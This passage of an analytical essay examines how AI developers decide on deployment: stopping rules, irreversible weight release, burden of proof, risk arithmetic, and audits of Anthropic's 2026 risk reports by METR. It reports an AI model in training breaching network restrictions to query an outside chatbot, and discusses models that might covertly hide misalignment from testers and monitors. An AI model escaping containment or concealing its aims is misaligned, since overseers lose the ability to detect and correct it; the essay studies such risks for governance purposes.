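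The rules already covered this in part. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any AI model that reaches the "critical" level of danger, whether or not the company means to deploy it. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still lists weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment among the gaps in the country's arrangements. In a staged release, the first decision to deploy comes when staff start using the AI model for real work, and that stage needs its own limit on harm and its own plan for stopping.

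### Who can stop, and whether they would

Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff or customers are using the model, it relies more on training the model to behave as intended and on automated filters that block dangerous requests and actions. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

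OpenAI has also built a central off switch for research. Its *Control Room* describes a system that halts an AI model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the switch itself breaks down, so that a technical fault can't leave the models running unsupervised.

A fast switch doesn't help much if the decision is slow. On 20 September, an AI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If people spent most of that time working out what had happened and what to do, cutting the last step to 35 seconds would have changed little. OpenAI's current system stops the work automatically when it detects that a model in research has reached the internet. Automatic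 stopping suits an event this clear-cut, but it is much harder to automate a response to signs that an AI model may be helping a few customers plan an attack.

Somebody also has to be willing to stop. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders also have to worry about revenue and rivals, but they sometimes choose delay anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in one kind of training in August 2026, and the company later shelved a planned release. Both decisions came before a public release, though. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would be more expensive and more embarrassing, and it could cause harm if, say, a hospital had no replacement ready.

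Competition makes stopping even harder. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. The company could evidently restrict a popular product for a practical reason, but restricting one over an ambiguous safety warning would be harder.

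One partial remedy is to write the stopping rule before the trial begins. For example, the company could decide that a single confirmed escape from a sandbox will freeze access for a week, and put someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch in charge of enforcing the rule. Managers could still overrule that person, but they would have to do it openly.

Another remedy is to give an outsider the power to order a stop. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold an AI model back. OpenAI wants developers to act together and governments to change developers' incentives.

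The UK government currently lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants it to close that gap. AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation to test models. If its experts consider a model dangerous and the company disagrees, nothing guarantees that the company will act. The committee also suggests that the UK may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A public authority wouldn't lose sales by stopping a release, but it would usually learn of a problem later than the company. A power to stop releases would therefore depend on prompt incident reports, which UK law doesn't yet require.

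### Published weights cannot be recalled

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Once a company publishes the weights, people can copy them, and the company cannot get them back. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) warned that it is difficult to stop a model's capabilities from spreading.

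In the payoff calculation, publishing the weights is the same as deploying to everyone at once, because noticing a problem afterwards no longer reduces the loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 500, publishing is worth more than holding the model back only if the chance of harm is below about 2%. If the company keeps the weights and has a 90% chance of catching a problem in time, staged release is worth more than holding back up to about a 10% chance of harm. Staged release could therefore be sensible for a model with a 5% chance of being harmful, even though publishing its weights would be a very bad decision.

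A company that eventually wants to publish an AI model's weights can first offer the model through its own service, while it can still decide not to publish. This trial would still miss anything that requires the weights, such as retraining the model to remove its safeguards, so testers would have to try that themselves before publication.

Supporters of publication can fairly reply that the benefits are permanent too. Researchers anywhere can study the model, and users keep access to it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. These benefits could justify a larger gain in the payoff table, but the developer still loses the ability to stop.

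The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close two separate gaps, the lack of safeguards for irreversible release and the lack of power to halt a deployment. Treating them separately makes sense because a government can order a company to switch off a service it runs, but that order would not affect copies of published weights on thousands of private computers. Any check on dangerous weights therefore has to come before publication.

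## One deployment judged four ways

This example and its figures are invented. A company wants to sell access to a new AI model for a year. Before testing began, its board decided that the yearly chance of a catastrophe had to stay below a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000. It defined a catastrophe as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the model. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that US nuclear regulators use the same figure for damage to a reactor's core. Four reviewers then read the same file, each using a different approach.

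The tester looks at the capability evaluations and passes the AI model. In 520 attempts, nobody got it to give useful help with a biological weapon, and its scores are well below the company's capability threshold.

The safety engineer reads the safety case, an argument that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. People have searched for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and are now 95% confident in it. The engineer approves the deployment if 95% is enough, but the board never said how much confidence it wanted.

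The risk analyst asks about the other 5%. If the argument is flawed, the analyst puts the risk at 1 in 100, so the total is

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 5 in 10,000

That is five times the limit, so the analyst rejects the deployment. To approve it with the same 1 in 100 figure, the analyst would need to be about 99.1% confident in the argument.

The decision theorist doesn't believe the 1 in 100 estimate of the risk under a flawed argument, and thinks anyone can defend only a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The total risk then lies between about 1.5 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000. The limit falls within that range, so the verdict depends on the decision rule.

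| How to treat the risk under a flawed argument | Total yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most plausible single figure, say 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 | Pass |
| Average 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, equally weighted | 1.4 in 1,000 | Fail |
| Assume the worst figure in the range | 5 in 1,000 | Fail |
| Require every figure in the range to give the same answer | 1.5 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000 | No verdict |

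All four reviewers did their arithmetic correctly. They disagree partly about facts and partly about values, and more testing can help resolve only the factual disagreements.

### Does finding nothing count as evidence?

The tester thinks 520 failed attempts are good evidence of safety. The safety engineer thinks they are one piece of evidence, and that someone still has to argue from them to the conclusion that the system is safe. The risk analyst worries about what the attempts missed. Any of these views can be right, depending on how rare the failures are.

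Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an AI model that gives harmful answers at some worrying rate with one that does so half as often, and calculates how far a clean record shifts the odds between them. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean record over 520 attempts cuts the odds that the AI model is the worse one by a factor of about 14. The worse one should have given about five harmful answers, so seeing none means a lot. Even a record with one harmful answer would favour the safer AI model. But if the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000, the same clean record shifts the odds by less than 3%. Below a rate of about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 independent attempts without a failure would not halve them. (These are rates of harmful answers, which are far more common than catastrophes.)

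Searching more skillfully for dangerous behavior helps more than searching longer. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack succeeds against a dangerous AI model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with routine prompts would take about 4,400 of them, at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack worked equally often against both models, its failure would not change the odds.

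So the tester and the risk analyst could settle much of this by running the same search on AI models known to have the dangerous ability and on others known to lack it. It would be harder to learn whether the results apply to real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. It says it is unclear whether such tests overstate or understate the risk. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development would help, but they are rare, expensive, and limited by law and ethics.

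### Who has to prove what

The limit falls inside the decision theorist's range, so nobody can prove that the deployment meets it or that it doesn't, and the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to prove that the risk is below the limit, it must hold back, because the top of the range is 50 times the limit. If critics have to prove that the risk is above the limit, the company can go ahead, because the bottom of the range is about a seventh of the limit.

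Companies that rely on capability evaluations usually leave the burden of proof with critics, because they deploy unless a test finds a problem. *Taking control* (2023) objects that the burden should be on the developer, and that the current approach lets dangerous work continue until it causes harm. Safety cases do put the burden on the developer, and Buhl and colleagues want developers to promise not to deploy future AI models until a safety case has passed internal review. Wasil and colleagues want regulators to set the limits and developers to prove that they meet them. They also want proof beyond good behaviour in tests. For example, a developer could show that its tools for examining a model's internal workings can tell an honest model from a deceptive one when both give identical answers.

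The other two approaches don't assign the burden to anyone in advance. An argument for holding back can be flawed too, so the risk analyst has to correct both options for error. Maxmin picks the option with the best worst case, so the burden falls on whichever option could go more badly wrong.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it created the risk, profits from it and is best placed to investigate it, while most of the people at risk never agreed to it. The case against is that refusing a deployment can also hurt people. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule against unproven risks forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, think the US drug regulator worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little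 about withholding useful ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

A strict burden of proof on new products can protect worse old ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, complain that new products must be proved safe while existing ones are presumed safe. Suppose the invented company's customers would otherwise stay on its previous AI model, which nobody has assessed and which carries a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000. A new model with a risk of 1.5 in 10,000 would exceed the limit, but rejecting it would leave the world with twice the risk. The sensible response is to assess the old model too, and perhaps withdraw it.

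*Taking control* concedes that experts don't yet know how to show that the most powerful systems are safe, so requiring full proof today would amount to banning them. Some people want that, but anyone who doesn't should say how much proof would be enough.

Evidence can show the consequences of each kind of mistake, but people still have to decide how to weigh them. If they consider a wrong release 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the company should be at least 99% sure that the AI model is safe before releasing it. If they consider the two equally bad, it only needs to be more than 50% sure. Choosing between these standards is mostly a value judgement, and the company shouldn't make it alone, because most of the harm from a wrong release falls on other people.

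### Whether to insist on a number

The risk analyst needs probabilities, and small changes in them matter. With 90% confidence in the safety case instead of 95%, the total risk would be 1 in 1,000. With 99%, it would be 1.1 in 10,000, just over the limit. A safety engineer might call any of these confidence levels "high". The tester needs a score but not a probability, and the decision theorist can use a range.

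Collman and colleagues argue that good engineering requires a numerical estimate, even if it is a guess, and improving it as people learn more. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers first estimates of how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, partly so that others can criticise and improve them. But it recommends using them for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risk to tackle first. The invented company needs more, because it has to compare its estimate with a fixed limit.

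External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case described the strength of the evidence in words instead of numbers in their main findings. DeepMind had argued that one of its AI models was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers explain that they could have calculated how strongly each test result supported this claim, but the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. In addition, the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would hold in deployment, which are separate questions. They still recommend trying the formal calculation if there is time, because it helps reviewers understand the evidence.

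Numbers can also mislead when the possible harm is enormous. Feakins and colleagues note that if analysts treat human extinction as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk look infinite. Every deployment with any such chance then gets the same score, whether the company is careful or careless. The researchers recommend weighing each further reduction in risk against its cost, as UK nuclear operators must.

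Researchers could test whether numbers mislead executives by giving some a percentage, others a range and others a description, and seeing which group makes better decisions in cases with known answers. The invented company has less choice about using numbers, because it already has a numerical limit. If its analysts won't give even an upper bound, nobody can say whether the deployment meets that limit.

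### Harms that nobody has described

Suppose a critic tells the company that its safety case covers every danger on its list, but that the list is probably incomplete. The tester has no test for this. The safety engineer wants a specific defeater, and the critic doesn't have one. The risk analyst can include the worry in the 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the decision theorist can widen the range, but in both cases somebody has to decide how much the worry should count.

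The best reason to count such harms is that engineers have repeatedly underestimated risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the risks that analysts knew about with the risks that turned out to exist. Just before the Challenger disaster, the chance of losing a space shuttle's crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. The first thorough study of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of operation, but three happened in roughly the first 15,000 years, two of them in the first 4,000. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk was 4 to 10 times the prediction.

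The invented company could apply this to its claimed risk of 1 in 100,000. Multiplying by five gives 5 in 100,000, which is within the limit, and multiplying by ten gives 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. This is much better than arguing about whether unknown dangers count at all, because both sides can look at the record and dispute the multiplier.

They would have reason to dispute the multiplier. The early Soviet Soyuz rockets, built in a hurry, had a total risk about ten times their known risk. The American Delta rocket had almost no risk beyond what was known, because it was based on an earlier rocket whose faults engineers had already found and fixed. An AI model that differs only slightly from its predecessor might similarly need a smaller multiplier than one trained in a new way. But nobody has a comparable record for AI, and the rockets improved because engineers learned from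 failures. Across several rocket programmes, it took about 40 flights for the total risk to halve.

The best reason not to count undescribed harms is that a critic could cite them to stop any deployment, and the company would have nothing to fix. Collman and colleagues would still want an estimate of the risk. Anthropic's 2025 framework left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that this wasn't a good reason, though a low estimate of the risk would have been.

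The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a compromise. It has a separate category, completeness uncertainty, that includes phenomena nobody has recognised yet. Its guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action, so an operator can respond to unknown dangers by watching for them as well as by adjusting the risk estimate. For an AI model, monitoring works only if the first signs of trouble come early enough for someone to act.

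Companies could collect some of the missing evidence by recording whether each incident was on their list of risks beforehand. If only two of a year's ten incidents were listed, the total risk of incidents was about five times the listed risk. The multiplier for catastrophes could be quite different, so how much benefit to give up for protection against a danger nobody can describe will remain partly a value judgement.

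### Where to put the caution

The risk analyst's 5 in 10,000 is an ordinary average over two possibilities, with no caution added, and someone who enjoyed taking risks should calculate it the same way. Caution means deliberately leaning towards the worse answer. Analysts can do that by choosing high values for the estimate, or they can report their most accurate estimate and the board can insist on a margin below the limit.

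Nichols and Zeckhauser want analysts to keep caution out of the estimate. They studied how US agencies assessed the risk of cancer from chemicals, and found that analysts chose the higher figure at step after step. If an estimate is the product of five factors and analysts double each one, the result is 32 times too high. The officials who read it may know that it tends to be too high, but few realise by how much.

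Such estimates can even lead people to choose the greater danger. In one of their examples, chemical A gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A cautious analyst reports 1 in 1,000 for B, so people choose A. But the average risk from B is 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A. A company could make the same mistake by preferring a familiar AI model with a known flaw to a new one that is probably better.

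A decision theorist could object that B's harm, if it exists, would affect many people at once. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that one large accident is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small ones, while the Dutch nuclear limits treat it as far worse. No experiment will settle this disagreement, but even someone who accepts the Dutch view can give large accidents more weight in the decision without changing the estimate of how likely they are.

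Finkel (1989), in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, defends some of the caution in the estimates. A few very high values can pull an average far above the typical case. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 units, but only about a fifth of the homes were above that. An estimate that looks exaggerated beside the typical case may therefore be close to the true average. Likewise, the invented deployment passes on the most plausible single figure but clearly fails on the average. Finkel adds that a "best estimate" involves a value judgement about which errors matter more. He wants analysts to report the whole range of values with the likelihood of each, so that officials can choose openly how cautious to be.

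This seems the best arrangement, and it also prevents people from counting the same caution twice. Suppose the company's analysts multiply their honest estimate by ten to be safe. The board doesn't know this and, also to be safe, approves only deployments with an estimated risk of at most a tenth of the limit. Each margin looks reasonable, but together the analysts and the board reject any deployment with an honest risk above 1 in a million, a hundred times stricter than the limit. Undescribed harms can also be counted twice, if the 5% chance of a flawed argument already covers dangers missing from the list and the analysts then multiply the risk by five to account for them.

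Combining cautious assumptions doesn't always produce a cautious answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that no single worst-case assumption suits every question. An assumption that gives the worst case for a system's average failure rate can be too optimistic when analysts reuse it to calculate how confident they should be that the rate is below some limit.

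The opposite mistake is to leave the caution out. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often omit the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. A company can guard against both mistakes by listing every margin, who added it, and the doubt it is meant to cover. The size of the margins is a value judgement, but anyone can check the list for doubts that are covered twice or not at all.

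### How each approach goes wrong

If the company required a pass from all four reviewers, it would approve fewer dangerous deployments (false passes) but stop more safe ones (false alarms).

| Approach | Its test for a calculated risk | Typical false pass | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Thorough tests with strong elicitation leave the AI model well below the capability threshold | Testers miss an ability that users later bring out | The AI model does well on tidy test problems but would be little help in a real attack |
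| Safety cases | The argument that the risk is below the limit survives a determined search for defeaters | Reviewers approve a persuasive argument that leaves out a harm or hides a weak step | The AI model is safe, but its developer can't resolve every doubt |
| Allowing for model uncertainty | The total risk is below the limit even after adding the risk from a flawed argument | Reviewers guess too low a risk for a flawed argument, or overlook an assumption that several arguments share | Reviewers guess too high a risk for a flawed argument, and the guess outweighs good evidence |
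| Deep-uncertainty decision theory | The choice holds up across the whole set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open | The set is too narrow, or the analysts left out the future that matters | One far-fetched probability at the top of the range decides the matter |

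## Auditing real decisions from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed enough about some of their 2026 decisions for outsiders to apply the six questions. Outsiders can only audit what became public, so a company may have been better prepared than it looks.

### The right conclusion from a weak survey

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on all its AI models, including those that only its staff used. One section covered the risk from AI that could automate research. Technical progress might speed up enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or AI models with dangerous goals of their own might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged that its best AI model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could handle long software tasks but was far from able to fully automate research. It rated this risk "very low".

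In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Some of that evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions needed to change. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

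A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 engineers whether its AI model could do a researcher's whole job (the figures here are invented). Nineteen say no and one doesn't reply. If that engineer had already got the model to do the job, the other 19 answers would count for very little.

METR also objected that the argument was mostly about full automation, although research could speed up a great deal before then. If an AI model did 80% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go five times faster. A survey that asked only whether the model could replace a researcher would not detect that speedup.

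On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. The evaluations are more convincing because, although METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was very uncertain, even the top of the interval, 66 hours, is much shorter than a research project that takes months.

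The February report only partly answers the first question, about harms and limits. Anthropic named the harms and considered both the risk its own AI models added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. But it rated the risks in words and did not say what probability of harm would have been too high.

It did worse on the second and third questions, since the survey didn't bound the risk and the argument left out partial automation. No one properly answered the fourth question, how likely the argument was to be wrong, until METR examined it about three months after the model's release. On the fifth, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but gave this judgement less than a page. Its answer to the sixth was to keep monitoring the model's research abilities, and METR recommended adding evidence that would give earlier warning.

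Anthropic could reply that its staff used Opus 4.6 every day and could see that it was nowhere near replacing them. When an AI model is that far below a limit, a rough survey may be good enough. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't help the published argument much, because Anthropic should then have described what its staff had seen the model fail to do. Anthropic agreed to revise the report. METR assessed the planned changes and, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

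### How the August report argued about misalignment

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company now had a more capable AI model, Mythos 5, and another, Model 2, which it used internally and had no plans to release. The report's longest argument concerns misalignment, which means an AI model acting on aims its developers didn't intend.

Anthropic divides misalignment into four kinds. Some is known from tests or use. Some may be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour almost everywhere, and some may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. Somebody could also build misalignment into a model on purpose. For the first three kinds, Anthropic asks how likely or harmful the misalignment is, and then whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

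| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Two more claims apply to the whole argument. One is that the AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do serious harm without people noticing. The other is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways harm could arise.

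This is much better than a single paragraph ending in "very low", because a critic can dispute one row of the table without disputing the others. The row about unknown, pervasive misalignment looks the most open to challenge. Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop a catastrophe in that case, so the case for low risk depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

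Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim. Experience with earlier AI models and tests of the current models each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

At least two of these reasons probably depend on the claim about covert capabilities, so that claim supports both columns of the table. If AI models could act covertly, the current ones might have hidden their misalignment from the testers. Earlier ones might have done the same, so the company's good experience with them would be less reassuring, and monitoring would also catch less.

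A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that if the AI models can't act covertly, there is a 0.5% chance that they have pervasive misalignment that would lead to a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.15%. If the models can act covertly, those chances might be 5% and 80%, for a risk of 4%. If Anthropic is 90% sure that they can't, the total is

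0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 4% ≈ 0.54%

About three-quarters of the total comes from the 10% chance that the company is wrong about covert capabilities. More tests of the models' ordinary behaviour would barely change the total, but better evidence about what they can conceal could change it a lot. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since the first limitation it lists is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

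The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, and using it could be an easy way to find contradictions and arithmetic errors. But the review adds little confidence in the assessment's conclusion, because the main question is whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy, and a favourable review from an untrustworthy model would not support it.

### Why "very low" became "low"

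In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its AI models "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the corresponding risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, "low". It said its arguments could still plausibly support "very low", and that it had raised the rating mainly because of general uncertainty.

This is a sensible answer to the fourth question, even if it can look inconsistent. A rating should allow for the chance that its supporting argument is wrong. The company was also assessing more capable AI models than in February, so there was less reason to trust the same argument.

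Because the ratings are in words, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the adjustment was. General uncertainty is also hard to reduce, because there is no specific question to investigate. If Anthropic had said, for instance, that most of the increase came from doubts about covert capabilities, readers would know which new evidence should lower the rating.

Another of Anthropic's safeguards had already failed, in a way that no one would have discovered by reasoning about AI models' motives. Anthropic uses filters to stop its AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report had listed those filters among the company's main protections while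 the gap was still open. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the extra risk may have been slight. But the company took 11 months to correct a mistake in a system it controlled, which is a poor answer to the sixth question.

In a March 2026 exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had time to fix these before August, but the exercise is still a reason to ask how often anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards that the report calls "likely" to work.

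METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were checking the company's reasoning using its own account of the facts. A review of this kind can find a bad inference, but it would be much less likely to discover that a filter was switched off. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

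Anthropic's best reply is that critics know about these weaknesses largely because it published them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his opinion of the company improved moderately, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. A company that published less would have given an auditor less to criticise, so ranking developers by the number of faults on record would be a mistake.

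### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

METR's complaint in May about partial automation soon became important. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and by August the question was whether the company's research had become twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products, and that the company thought this had made its research significantly faster. In the public report, Anthropic said the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2".

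The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the overall speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

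"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately reported the best estimate. But if that estimate is 1.97 and its uncertainty is much larger than 0.03, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is not far below 50%. Readers of the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

On 5 November, METR published its own estimates after a much longer investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

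| Basis of the estimate | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI models on its own combined benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AI models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its AI models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work could be slower.

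These figures measure how fast the AI models improved, whatever the cause, while the August statement was about how much AI assistance had sped up research. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. A company could therefore be above or below a limit of two depending on which quantity the limit refers to. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since February, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the later results against a limit fixed in advance.

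METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

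Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it didn't concede that its August statement had been wrong.

If the threshold already covered expected progress, that reasoning seems to have been available in August. A company whose indicator stands at 1.97, and whose AI models are getting better at research, should expect to pass two fairly soon. Treating 1.97 as a crossing would also have been safer, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary preparation, while a late warning leaves less time to prepare.

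Anthropic could reply that it had good reason to think 1.97 was too high, and that METR agreed about the actual risk. METR also found the gap between the public and private wording only because Anthropic had handed over both versions, which counts in the company's favour on the fourth question. Still, the public had to wait nearly three months to learn how uncertain the August statement was.

It is also unclear how much crossing a threshold should change what Anthropic does. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that its current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't provide enough assurance of safety. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility, and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Flexibility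 has some value when nobody knows what the next AI model will be like. But a threshold that doesn't commit the company to a particular action mostly starts a discussion, so the company has to argue the fifth question, whether going ahead is still right given what remains unknown, afresh each time.

### What the reviewer could see and publish

All these criticisms of Anthropic depend on how far readers can trust METR. Money is probably a small concern, since Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and used free access to the company's AI models mostly to analyse data. Access is a bigger concern, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite. But METR criticised the February report quite severely and received much better access a few months later.

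The November assessment was far more thorough than the October review. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. The assessors interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased AI models.

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact anything and to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions while it was checking the text. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can distort the public record even when each published review is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three most critical. Readers see seven favourable reviews, each truthfully stating that the company removed nothing. Under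 terms Anthropic announced in October, it can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto their publication.

Redactions at least let readers see that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

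Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But the public is left with METR's word instead of the evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Another evaluator might therefore have reached a different figure from the same documents.

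The November assessment is therefore strong evidence that somebody competent checked Anthropic's claims, but weaker evidence for any particular number. To remedy this, a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and report whether it agrees, or a public authority could receive the full text. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena it from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. This would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

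### The release that OpenAI shelved

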